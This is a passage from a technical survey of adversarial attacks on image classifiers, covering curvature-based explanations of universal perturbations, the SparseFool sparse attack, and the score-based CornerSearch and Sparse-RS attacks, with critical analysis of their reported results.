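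The conclusion is that one vector $v$, with the same sign for every image, fools at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images and has length at most

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

More curvature makes both terms smaller. A larger $m$ weakens the flat theorem but helps here, because a random direction in a large subspace is almost perpendicular to any given normal and so hardly moves the image back from its boundary before the curvature takes effect. The proof draws $v$ at random from the subspace and shows that, on average, it fools the required share of images, so at least one vector must fool at least that share.

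This proof also gives a method of attack, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested on a LeNet network for CIFAR-10. They measured the boundary's curvature near 100 training images by computing second derivatives, averaged the results, and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. When they kept only a few directions, the boundary near 1,000 new images also had clearly positive average curvature in those directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of unseen images, and were a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool most images. The 2016 algorithm had a similar fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

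The universal perturbations from the 2016 algorithm also pointed in strongly curved directions on both LeNet and CaffeNet, although that algorithm does not measure curvature. Random directions were nearly flat. The subspace can also explain three earlier observations. It contains many different universal perturbations, so retraining against ten of them leaves others available, and shuffling the images can produce nearly perpendicular ones. The subspaces of LeNet and Network in Network also partly overlap, which would let perturbations transfer between the two networks.

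The evidence for the theorem's assumptions is less complete than the fooling rate suggests. The theorem requires the curvature to exceed $\kappa$ in nearly every direction of the subspace, which an average curvature above zero does not show. The 85% fooling rate comes from a small network on 32×32 images. For ImageNet, the 2017 analysis includes cross-sections of the boundary but no fooling rate for random vectors from the curved subspace.

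### Curved directions and classification

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, studied how networks use these curved directions. They repeated the curvature analysis for the boundary between each class and all the others. Moving an image either way along a positively curved direction for the class "frog" made the network more likely to predict "frog". Moving it along a negatively curved direction made that prediction less likely, and moving it along a flat direction had almost no effect.

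The curves of class score against distance moved along a given direction had nearly the same shape for most images, only shifted up or down. The score is therefore roughly the sum of a part that depends on the image's component along that direction and a part that depends on the rest of the image. Adding to that component has an effect that hardly depends on the image, which gives a simple reason why one perturbation can work on many images.

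Jetley and colleagues then kept only the components of the images along the most curved directions. In many cases, the network classified the images about as well as before with only a few of these directions. DeepFool and universal perturbations also had much of their length along the same directions. Jetley and colleagues concluded that a network cannot ignore these directions without losing accuracy.

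A test with AlexNet on ImageNet supports this. Shrinking each image from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarging it again, which discards fine detail, lowered DeepFool's fooling rate from 100% to 41.7%. It also lowered the network's accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised the fooling rate to 88.3%.

Their results also suggest that the two geometric explanations, one based on normals and the other on curvature, identify the same sensitive directions. Ordering directions by the singular values of DeepFool perturbations, which point along the normals, gave much the same pattern of accuracy as ordering them by curvature.

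### Evidence from class-wise perturbations

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute one perturbation per class without using any images. They remove the network's activation functions and replace max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, with averaging. The result is a linear network with a weight vector $u_j$ for each class $j$. The perturbation against class $j$ is

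$$\Delta_j = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u_{-j} - u_j),$$

where $\bar u_{-j}$ is the average weight vector of the other classes and $\epsilon$ is the ℓ∞ limit. It fooled 34% to 52% of images on five ImageNet networks. The attacker has to know an image's class to choose the right perturbation, so this is an easier task than fooling all classes with one vector.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the singular-value experiment on MNIST, with per-image perturbations from the fast gradient sign method. On an ordinary network, the singular values fell quickly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled 36% of images on average. This agrees with the earlier result on CaffeNet. On an adversarially trained network, the per-image perturbations did not lie in a small subspace. The singular values fell more slowly, and the fooling rate was only 1.7%.

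The low-dimensional subspace is therefore a property of particular networks, not of image classifiers in general. The 1.7% is weak evidence on its own, because adversarial training makes a network harder to fool in any direction. The slower decay of the singular values is better evidence, because it depends on the directions of the perturbations, not on whether they succeed.

A second experiment seems to conflict with the curvature theorem. Gupta and colleagues fitted flat hyperplanes to the boundaries between pairs of MNIST classes. On the ordinary network, 38 of 81 fits had a predicted $R^2$ of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with none of 81 on the adversarially trained network. They conclude that the decision boundaries of ordinary networks are largely linear.

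The two findings are compatible because the curvature theorem requires strong curvature in only a few of the thousands of directions, and the 2017 analysis itself found most directions nearly flat. Gupta and colleagues' own comparison also shows the limits of a linear model. On VGG-16, an attack that linearised the network around each image and pushed towards the average of the other classes succeeded on 96.2% of images. When the attack instead used the network without its activation functions, it succeeded on 46.0%.

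### Explanations from features and dimension

Zhang and colleagues divide explanations of universal perturbations into geometric ones and ones based on features, the patterns a network uses to recognise a class. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) argues for features. It compares how strongly the image and the perturbation each influence the network's output. The network responds to a universal perturbation as if it were the object and the image were background noise, whereas a per-image perturbation behaves like noise by itself and works only in combination with its image. Some universal perturbations aimed at the class "sea lion" contain shapes that a person can recognise as sea lions.

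Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that targeted universal perturbations have properties closer to human perception than per-image perturbations do. However, the universal perturbations contained much less of the signal from which another network can learn to classify ordinary images, so they are not simply stronger versions of the features in per-image perturbations.

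The feature explanation does not necessarily contradict the geometric one. Jetley and colleagues also describe their curved directions as features, and the two explanations differ mainly in whether they start from the boundary or from the pattern. Unlike the two theorems, the feature explanation does not predict how long a universal perturbation has to be.

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why one perturbation can work on many images, without relying on curvature or recognisable patterns. In its simplest model, the images of two classes fill two overlapping balls of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and a flat boundary lies halfway between the centres. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre. Nearly all images of one class are therefore at almost the same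 distance from the boundary, so a perturbation that causes one of them to be misclassified will usually work on another.

They prove that if a perturbation pushes one image past the boundary by more than $\gamma$, it also fools a second image of the same class with a probability of at least

$$\Big(1 - \big(1-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{4}\big)^{n/2}\Big)^2$$

when images are evenly distributed in each ball. For $\gamma = 0.1$, this is 39% for the 784 values of an MNIST image and 96% for the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. Sutton and colleagues extend the result to boundaries that are not flat, although steep slopes weaken the bound. Real images are far from evenly distributed in a ball, and with a flat boundary the same perturbation pushes the other class away from it. The model does show that universality within a class can arise without curvature.

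### What a sparse universal perturbation would need

A sparse universal perturbation must work across many images and be concentrated on a few coordinates. The curvature theorem guarantees only the first property. It uses only ℓ2 lengths and curvature, and rotating the coordinate axes changes neither. But a rotation can turn a vector with one non-zero entry into one with no zeros, so no condition on lengths and curvature alone can ensure sparsity.

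A sparse perturbation can have the same ℓ2 norm as a dense one. Changing 100 colour values by 200 levels each gives a norm of exactly 2,000, the limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for their dense perturbations. But the box constraint can limit such large changes. A colour value already at its maximum cannot rise, so the same sparse perturbation would have its full effect on some images and lose part of it on others.

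An attacker also cannot expect to find a sparse vector just by searching the shared subspace. In a 100-dimensional subspace in general position, an attacker can set only 99 chosen coordinates to zero, which for a 224×224 colour image leaves 150,429 of the 150,528 colour values changed. The subspace of a real network is not in general position and may contain much sparser vectors. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) counts small patches, which change only a small part of the image, as another form of universal perturbation. Whether a few scattered pixels can also act as a universal perturbation depends on how the network's sensitive directions line up with individual pixels, which the theory does not constrain.

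## SparseFool: treating the decision boundary as locally flat, 2018–2019

A sparse perturbation is easy to compute when the decision boundary is flat, because the attacker needs only the boundary's normal and its distance from the image. Modas and colleagues built SparseFool on the observation that a deep network's boundary is nearly flat in most directions near any one image. They released this white-box, minimum-norm attack in 2018 and published it at a computer vision conference in 2019. It computes a separate perturbation for each image and, to their knowledge, was the first sparse attack to work both reliably and quickly on large images.

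### Why clipping breaks the ℓ1 step

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that DeepFool's loop also works with the ℓ1 step, which puts the whole change on the colour value with the largest weight. When Modas and colleagues tried this ℓ1-DeepFool on VGG-16, it changed the label of almost 100% of the ImageNet images by altering 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels of a 224×224 image. But the loop does not keep colour values between 0 and 255, and when they clipped the finished images to that range, the fooling rate dropped to 13%.

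Clipping pixel values to the valid range usually does little to weaken a dense attack, because the attack changes each value only slightly and few values leave the range. An attack that relies on 19 pixels needs a large change in each, and clipping can remove much of that change.

Modas and colleagues also tried clipping inside the loop, so that every step started from a valid image, but this did not improve the results, probably because the loop keeps choosing the same colour value. If the value with the largest weight is already at 255 and has to rise, clipping undoes the increase and the next step tries it again. On a perfectly flat boundary the weights would never change, so the loop would never end.

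*Mind the box* (2021) found a related fault in attacks that limit the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. The perturbed image must satisfy both the ℓ1 limit and the box constraint. Existing attacks only approximated the projection onto the set of such images, so they could not reach parts of it and were weaker as a result. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute as the approximation.

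### Replacing the boundary with a hyperplane

SparseFool makes the valid range part of the problem from the start:

$$\min_r \|r\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x+r)\neq c(x), \qquad l \le x+r \le u,$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values allowed for each entry. The bounds are simple to handle. The condition on the label is the hard part, because it depends on the whole network, so Modas and colleagues replace the network's boundary with a hyperplane. For this they need one point on the boundary and the normal there.

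SparseFool finds the point by running the ordinary ℓ2 version of DeepFool. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its last point, $x_B$, lies just past the boundary. SparseFool uses DeepFool's dense perturbation only to locate the boundary.

The normal comes from two gradients. Let $f_o$ be the score of the original class and $f_a$ the score of the class predicted at $x_B$. The two scores are almost equal at $x_B$. As *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* derives, they cancel in a first-order expansion around that point, which leaves the hyperplane

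$$w^\top(x' - x_B) = 0, \qquad w = \nabla f_a(x_B) - \nabla f_o(x_B).$$

Here $x'$ is any point on the hyperplane. The weight $w_j$ is the rate at which the wrong class's score minus the original class's score increases as colour value $j$ is raised. SparseFool takes its gradients at the boundary, where the linear model has to be accurate, rather than at the current image as DeepFool does.

The attack is untargeted because DeepFool moves the image towards whichever class seems closest. For a targeted version, Modas and colleagues suggest running DeepFool towards a chosen class.

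### Closing the gap one colour value at a time

The distance still to cover is the gap $g = w^\top(x_B - x)$, measured in units of score. SparseFool's inner loop closes it as follows:

1. Among the colour values that the loop has not yet used, pick the one with the largest absolute weight, $|w_d|$.
2. Move it by $g/w_d$, the amount that would close the whole gap by itself.
3. If the new value lies outside the bounds, set it to the nearest bound.
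4. Recompute the gap. If it is zero, stop. Otherwise, exclude this colour value and return to step 1.

The exclusion in step 4 fixes ℓ1-DeepFool's failure. A colour value that has reached its bound cannot contribute any more, so the loop moves on to the next one.

Take an image with three values, $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5)$, all of which must stay between 0 and 1. Let $w = (4, 2, 1)$ and let the gap be 2.0. The first value has the largest weight and would have to rise by $2.0/4 = 0.5$, to 1.1. The loop caps it at 1.0, so it rises by only 0.4 and closes $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ of the gap. The second value closes the remaining 0.4 by rising $0.4/2 = 0.2$, to 0.6. The loop stops at $(1.0, 0.6, 0.5)$ without changing the third value.

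The ℓ2 step spreads the same work over all three values. Its size is $2.0/(4^2+2^2+1^2) = 0.095$ times $w$, or $(0.381, 0.190, 0.095)$.

| Method | Resulting image | Values changed | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 step, then clipping | (1.0, 0.4, 0.5) | 1 | 1.6 of 2.0 |
| SparseFool's inner loop | (1.0, 0.6, 0.5) | 2 | 2.0 |
| ℓ2 step | (0.981, 0.590, 0.595) | 3 | 2.0 |

For a flat boundary, the inner loop finds the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, because it puts each unit of change where it closes the most of the gap, but it does not always change the fewest values. Suppose the first value starts at 0.9 instead of 0.6 and the gap is 1.2. The loop raises the first value by 0.1, which closes 0.4, and then the second by 0.4, which closes the remaining 0.8, for a total change of 0.5. Raising only the second value, from 0.4 to 1.0, would also have closed the gap, with a total change of 0.6. SparseFool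 ranks the values by weight alone, not by how far each can move the score within its range, so it can change values that are already near their bound.

The inner loop never runs the network. Once $w$ is known, each step takes only a comparison and a few multiplications, so the computation avoids the quadratic growth with image size that made JSMA's search over pairs impractical.

### Repeating the procedure when the boundary bends

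Modas and colleagues expected one round to be enough, but in many cases the label had not changed when the image reached the hyperplane. They attribute this to the decision boundary being flat only locally.

A sparse step is long, so it easily leaves the region where the boundary is roughly flat. Suppose 10,000 colour values all have a weight of 1 and the gap is $g$. The ℓ2 step to the hyperplane has length $g/100$. Reaching the hyperplane by changing only one value takes a step of length $g$, which is a hundred times as long, and nearly all of that movement is parallel to the hyperplane. The real boundary may curve away over that distance.

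SparseFool therefore has an outer loop. Until the label changes, it runs DeepFool again from the partly altered image to find a new boundary point and normal, then repeats the inner loop. The final perturbation is the difference between the last image and the first, so it can include changes to colour values from every round.

Curvature measurements partly support the flat model. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature in every direction along the boundary at the boundary point closest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For both LeNet and Network in Network, most curvatures were approximately zero, but a minority were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards negative ones.

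However, adversarial perturbations tend to point in the curved directions, as Jetley and colleagues also found. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 directions in which the boundary curved most across different images. A random vector has about 25% of its length in the subspace that these directions span, but DeepFool-style perturbations had 64% on LeNet and 60% on Network in Network. Low average curvature is therefore only limited evidence that an attack can treat the boundary as flat, because attacks tend to move in directions that are more curved than average.

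Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated such measurements on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. At every point they examined, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, and it curved much more in the directions of adversarial perturbations than in random ones. Near the images, the average curvature for ordinarily trained networks tended to be negative, meaning in their convention that the boundary bends away from the image. This would explain why one round of SparseFool often falls short, because after an image moves sideways, the boundary is farther away than the hyperplane predicts.

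### Aiming past the boundary

Modas and colleagues found that the attack works better if it aims beyond the boundary. Instead of the hyperplane through $x_B$, SparseFool uses a parallel one through

$$x + \lambda(x_B - x), \qquad \lambda \ge 1.$$

This multiplies the gap by $\lambda$. In the worked example, $\lambda = 1.5$ raises it from 2.0 to 3.0. The first two values, both at 1.0, close only 2.8 of it, so the third has to rise by 0.2 as well. The larger margin makes the label more likely to change but requires changing one more value.

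The same trade-off appeared on 4,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3, where Modas and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 1 to 6. Values near 1 gave the sparsest perturbations but took more rounds and fooled the network less often. Higher values changed more pixels but sometimes needed only one round. In the published version, the median number of changed pixels ranges from roughly 40 to 120. Modas and colleagues call $\lambda$ the algorithm's only parameter and set it to 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10. SparseFool could therefore have found sparser perturbations on CIFAR-10, though a lower setting would probably have failed on some images.

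### Limiting how much each pixel changes

The bounds $l$ and $u$ can be tighter than 0 and 255. To make the changed pixels less visible, Modas and colleagues let each colour value move by at most $\delta$ from its original value, within the valid range. In the worked example, $\delta = 0.3$ would stop the first value at 0.9 and the second at 0.7. Together these changes close 1.8 of the gap, and the third value has to change to close the rest, so a tighter limit on each change means that more values must change.

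They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-101. The fooling rate was 100% for every $\delta$ they tried, and they report that the number of changed pixels stays almost constant once $\delta$ exceeds about 25. In their own examples, $\delta$ has a larger effect. The table gives the share of pixels that SparseFool changed in two images they show at three settings.

| Image after the attack | $\delta = 255$ | $\delta = 30$ | $\delta = 10$ |
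|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an amphibian | 0.227% | 1.058% | 4.296% |
| Classified as an Arabian camel | 0.169% | 0.839% | 3.202% |

Reducing $\delta$ from 255 to 30 made both perturbations change nearly five times as many pixels. For the first image, at 224×224, the count rose from 114 to 531. The claim that the count stays nearly constant is based on a graph whose axis runs to 12,000 pixels, where such a rise hardly shows. Limiting $\delta$ hides the perturbation better, but much of the sparsity is lost well before $\delta$ falls to 25.

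### SparseFool against JSMA and the one-pixel attack

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with two earlier attacks on the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using the same type of graphics card throughout. JSMA is a targeted attack, so they gave it a random target and counted any change of label as a success. For the one-pixel attack, they started with one pixel and added another each time the search failed. This takes so long that they used only 100 images. In the table, the pixel figures are medians over successful attacks and the times are averages.

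| Dataset and network | Attack | Fooling rate | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | SparseFool | 99.93% | 1.66% (13) | 0.14 |
| | JSMA | 95.73% | 4.85% (38) | 0.66 |
| | One-pixel | 100% | 9.43% (74) | 310.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | SparseFool | 100% | 1.07% (11) | 0.34 |
| | JSMA | 98.12% | 2.25% (23) | 6.28 |
| | One-pixel | 100% | 0.15% (1.5) | 102.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SparseFool | 100% | 1.27% (13) | 0.69 |
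| | JSMA | 100% | 3.91% (40) | 8.73 |
| | One-pixel | 100% | 0.20% (2) | 167.4 |

SparseFool beat JSMA on every measure except the fooling rate on ResNet-18, where both reached 100%. Its speed advantage grew with image size, from about 5 times faster on MNIST to 13 and 18 times faster on the two CIFAR-10 networks.

Whether SparseFool or the one-pixel attack changes fewer pixels depends on the dataset. On MNIST, the one-pixel attack changed more than five times as many pixels as SparseFool. It has to search for the positions and values of all the pixels at once, and with dozens of pixels, a few hundred candidates can't cover the possible combinations well. On CIFAR-10, where one or two pixels are often enough, SparseFool changed about seven times as many pixels as the one-pixel attack on VGG-19 and more than six times as many on ResNet-18.

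On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack found perturbations several times sparser than SparseFool's, even though it saw only class probabilities and SparseFool had the network's gradients. Modas and colleagues explain that SparseFool solves the ℓ1 problem for a linearised boundary, not the original ℓ0 problem, and that its solution is often suboptimal unless the image lies very close to the boundary. They chose to give up some sparsity for speed. On CIFAR-10 SparseFool was about 270 times faster than the one-pixel attack, and by their account it needed about a hundredth of the queries. Later attacks found sparser perturbations than SparseFool without searching as slowly as the one-pixel attack.

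### ImageNet in five to ten seconds

Modas and colleagues ran SparseFool on 4,000 ImageNet images with four standard networks, and it changed the predicted label of every image. As a control, they set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255. The number of values changed in each colour channel equalled SparseFool's median for that network.

| Network | Accuracy | SparseFool fooling rate | Pixels changed | Seconds per image | Fooling rate of random changes |
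|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 100% | 0.18% | 5.09 | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 100% | 0.23% | 8.07 | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.65% | 100% | 0.29% | 10.07 | 14.5% |
| Inception v3 | 77.45% | 100% | 0.14% | 4.94 | 9.6% |

On 224×224 images, the figures for VGG-16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 correspond to about 90, 115 and 146 pixels. Attacking ResNet-101 took about 12 times as long as attacking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, although its images have 49 times as many pixels and the network is much deeper.

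The VGG-16 result also gives a rough idea of what the box constraint costs. ℓ1-DeepFool needed 0.037% of the pixels when it could ignore the valid range, and SparseFool needed 0.18% to succeed within it, about five times as many. (The comparison is inexact, since the first figure is an average and the second a median.)

The random control shows that the choice of pixels matters, since not just any hundred or so extreme pixels will fool the classifier. But the control is easier to beat than it looks, because it always stopped at SparseFool's median number of changes, and half of the images needed more than that even from SparseFool. It also seems to have had only one try per image, with no chance to search. The control cannot show how close SparseFool comes to the fewest pixels possible.

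The networks were 72% to 78% accurate, so they misclassified more than a fifth of the images before any attack. If those images are easier to attack, the median over correctly classified images is somewhat higher.

### A network trained to resist dense attacks

Modas and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations, which could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The network was 82.17% accurate, about ten percentage points below the normally trained one.

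SparseFool still changed the label of every image. The median share of changed pixels nearly doubled, from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from 13 pixels to 25, while the average time fell from 0.69 to 0.3 seconds. Modas and colleagues describe the change in sparsity as slight, which understates the increase, although most of the image was still unchanged.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* attributes the faster attack to the very small curvature of the decision boundary in adversarially trained networks, which makes SparseFool's hyperplane more accurate. Paiton and colleagues found the same flattening, which was stronger near the images than farther away, and observed that the training method affects curvature much more than the architecture does. Adversarial training also pushed the boundary away from the images.

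Gupta and colleagues could fit flat hyperplanes to many class boundaries of an ordinary MNIST network but to none of an adversarially trained one. This result and that of Paiton and colleagues can both hold, because Gupta and colleagues fitted one hyperplane to the whole boundary between two classes, while Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at single points. A boundary can be nearly flat around each image and still face in different directions around different images. SparseFool needs only local flatness, since it fits a new hyperplane for every image. An attack that uses one perturbation for all images would also need the boundary's normals to point in similar directions across images.

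*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* goes further and suggests that robustness to ℓ1 and to ℓ∞ perturbations is in some way mutually exclusive, because the two kinds of attack exploit different image features. The doubled pixel count is evidence against a strict version of this claim, since training against dense perturbations gave some protection against sparse ones, though much less than a defender would want.

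### Transfer to other networks

SparseFool needs the target's gradients in every round, first to run DeepFool and then to compute the normal. An attacker without those gradients has to rely on perturbations transferring from a substitute network. Modas and colleagues tested this transfer with three of the ImageNet networks. Each row of the table gives the network they used to compute the perturbations, and each column gives the network they attacked. The last row repeats the random control's results.

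| Computed for | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 25.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.2% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Random changes | 18.2% | 13.2% | 14.5% |

Modas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations transfer only to some extent, and better from larger to smaller architectures. They take this as a sign that the networks share some semantic information. The random control makes this conclusion doubtful, because in three of the six transfers the perturbation fooled the target less often than random changes did.

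Those were the three cases in which SparseFool had needed fewer pixels on the source network than on the target. The random control changed as many pixels as SparseFool needed on the target, so it altered more of the image than the source perturbation did. In the other three cases, the source perturbation changed more pixels than the control and did better. The apparent advantage of larger networks as sources could therefore come largely from the number of changed pixels. Modas and colleagues would have had to compare perturbations of equal size to separate the effect of network size from that of pixel count.

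Dense universal perturbations transferred between networks far better than sparse ones. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* suggests that dense perturbations use more directions shared by networks, while sparse ones are more specific to one architecture.

### "Universal features" and universal perturbations

SparseFool computes a new perturbation for every image, but the changed pixels often fall in similar places. On CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues saw that many perturbations of animal images alter the eyes, ears, nose or mouth, which they call "universal features". Some perturbations also seemed to imitate the new class. When the label changed from "bird" to "plane", the altered pixels resembled parts of an aircraft, and when it changed to "deer", they often appeared above the head like antlers.

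The pattern was weaker on ImageNet. Perturbations of animal images clustered around the head, but not consistently on any one part of it, and many spread to other areas. For the same image of a Chihuahua or an ostrich, the perturbations for VGG-16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 all lay around the important parts of the animal, but the arrangement of pixels differed between networks.

These observations come from looking at examples, without a count of how often each region was hit. Heads take up much of many animal pictures, so some of the changed pixels would fall on them by chance. Comparing the results with randomly placed pixels, or with the share of the image that the head covers, would have strengthened the evidence.

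Even if the pattern is real, it is not a universal perturbation. Two perturbations can both alter a dog's eyes but share no pixels, because the eyes are in different places in the two images. One perturbation can also brighten a pixel that the other darkens. The later thesis avoids the confusion by calling the regions "common features". Modas and colleagues did not apply the perturbation from one image to another, which is the test for universality. Later researchers extended SparseFool to many images at once.

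## Score-based attacks overtake the white-box attacks of their day, 2019–2023

On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack changed far fewer pixels than SparseFool even though it used only class probabilities, but it took minutes per image. Score-based attacks published from 2019 onwards kept this advantage and needed much less computation. By 2022 one of them, Sparse-RS, was outperforming the white-box attacks of the time on ImageNet.

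### CornerSearch: test every pixel, then combine

CornerSearch, the score-based attack from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, considers only eight colours for each pixel. If red, green and blue each run from 0 to 1, the possible colours fill a cube. Its eight corners are the colours in which every channel is either 0 or 1, such as black, white and pure red. CornerSearch works as follows:

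1. Change one pixel to each of the eight corner colours in turn, record the scores, and do the same for every other pixel. If any of these changes alters the label, stop.
2. For each wrong class, rank the one-pixel changes by how far that class's score then lies above the original class's score. Make one more ranking that uses whichever wrong class scores highest.
3. Draw $k$ changes from the top $N$ of a ranking, apply them together and check the label. Start with $k=2$ and raise $k$ when a set number of draws has failed.

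Higher-ranked changes are more likely to be drawn. The change at rank $i$ is drawn with probability $(2N-2i+1)/N^2$, which is equivalent to drawing two ranks at random and keeping the better one. With $N=100$, the probability in each draw is 1.99% for the first change and 0.01% for the hundredth.

JSMA and the greedy local search add pixels step by step, so a poor early choice stays in the perturbation. CornerSearch draws each combination of pixels from scratch, and a graphics card can evaluate many combinations in parallel. But it ranks pixels by their individual effects, so it can overlook pixels that are effective only in combination.

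The table compares attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a Network in Network classifier. Pixel counts are medians.

| Attack | Access | MNIST success | MNIST pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | white-box | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | white-box | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | white-box | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
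| Pointwise | label only | 92.35% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | scores | 97.38% | 7 | 99.56% | 2 |

CornerSearch had the lowest median on both datasets. It failed on a few images because it stopped at 50 pixels.

CornerSearch's first step takes eight queries per pixel, or 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224×224 image, before the attack tries any combinations. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool. It succeeded on 93.26% of 89 images, changing a median of 50 pixels, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them with a median of 101. These medians are hard to compare because the attacks succeeded on different sets of images. With a limit of 100 pixels, CornerSearch did better, succeeding on 64.0% of images compared with 49.4% for SparseFool.

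The corner colours stand out in most images, so a variant, σ-CornerSearch, only brightens or darkens pixels, by an amount that depends on how much the neighbouring pixels vary, and leaves uniform areas alone. This makes the attack much weaker. When allowed to change 100 pixels, σ-CornerSearch lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 88.38% on clean images to 52.4%. Unrestricted CornerSearch lowered it to 2.2% with 10 pixels.

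### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Croce and colleagues kept the corner colours but dropped the test of every pixel. Their attack, Sparse-RS, fixes the number of changed pixels $k$ in advance and looks for a good set by random search:

1. Pick $k$ pixels at random and give each a random corner colour. Query the classifier and compute the margin by which the correct class leads.
2. Restore some of the changed pixels to their original colours, and give the same number of unchanged pixels random corner colours.
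3. Query the classifier with the new image. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

For a targeted attack, Sparse-RS replaces the margin with a loss that falls as the target class becomes more probable.

The swaps shrink during the search, much as step sizes do in gradient descent. With $k=50$ and a limit of 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS first swaps seven or eight pixels at a time. It swaps four after 50 queries, three after 200, and one from query 4,000 onwards. Croce and colleagues found that keeping the swaps small throughout still gave a high success rate but took more queries, while keeping them large made the attack fail more often.

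They tested Sparse-RS on the correctly classified images among 500 from ImageNet, with a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 network.

| Pixels changed | Network | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | VGG | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| 50 | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| 150 | VGG | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| 150 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few difficult images take most of the queries. With 150 pixels on VGG, half of the images took no more than 25 queries, so the attack succeeded on them before the swaps first shrank. Like the random control in the SparseFool experiments, Sparse-RS starts from randomly chosen extreme pixels, but it can then improve on them.

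### A query bound for a linear classifier

Croce and colleagues proved a bound on the number of queries in a simplified case, where the classifier is linear with two classes, each of its $d$ inputs is 0 or 1, and the attack flips $k$ of them. Each flip changes the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs. An attacker who knows the weights flips the $k$ inputs that lower the correct class's score most. An attacker who sees only the scores could first measure the effect of every input, which takes about $d$ queries, or about 150,000 for the 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 image.

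Random search can take far fewer queries if the attacker accepts any $k$ inputs among the $m$ best. Suppose $i$ of the $k$ flipped inputs are already among the $m$ best, and the attack swaps one input at a time. A swap increases $i$ if it removes one of the other $k-i$ inputs and brings in one of the $m-i$ good inputs not yet chosen. The probability of this is

$$\frac{k-i}{k}\cdot\frac{m-i}{d-k}.$$

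The expected number of queries for this step is the inverse of the probability. The count $i$ never falls, because the attack accepts only swaps that lower the score. Adding up the steps from $i=0$ to $k-1$ gives the expected total, which has a simple upper bound:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{k(d-k)}{(k-i)(m-i)} < \frac{k(d-k)(\ln k+2)}{m-k}.$$

Take $d=150{,}528$, $k=50$ and $m=10{,}000$. The first good input takes about 15 queries on average. The last takes about 756, because the swap has to remove the one remaining bad input out of 50. The bound for the whole search is

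$$150{,}478\times 50\times\frac{3.91+2}{9{,}950}\approx 4{,}500,$$

and the exact sum is about 3,400.

The result depends heavily on $m$. If the attack succeeds only with the 50 best inputs, the expected number of queries is about 12 million, far more than the 150,528 needed to measure every input. The bound falls below 150,528 only when $m$ exceeds about 350. Random search therefore has an advantage only if many different sets of inputs fool the classifier, and the proof does not establish that they do.

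The bound also depends on whether $k$ counts pixels or colour values. Fifty pixels hold 150 colour values, and Croce and colleagues use $k=150$ when they plot the expected number of queries. With $m=10{,}000$, this raises the bound to about 16,000.

The assumption that each input has a fixed effect also fails for real networks. Croce and colleagues point out that most modern networks are piecewise linear, so the analysis holds approximately in a small enough neighbourhood of the image. But a sparse attack sets pixels to extreme colours, which can easily move the image out of that neighbourhood. The bound shows that random search can need fewer queries than measuring every weight, but it does not predict how many a real attack will take. The median of 88 queries on VGG is far lower than either bound.

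### Sparse-RS against white-box attacks

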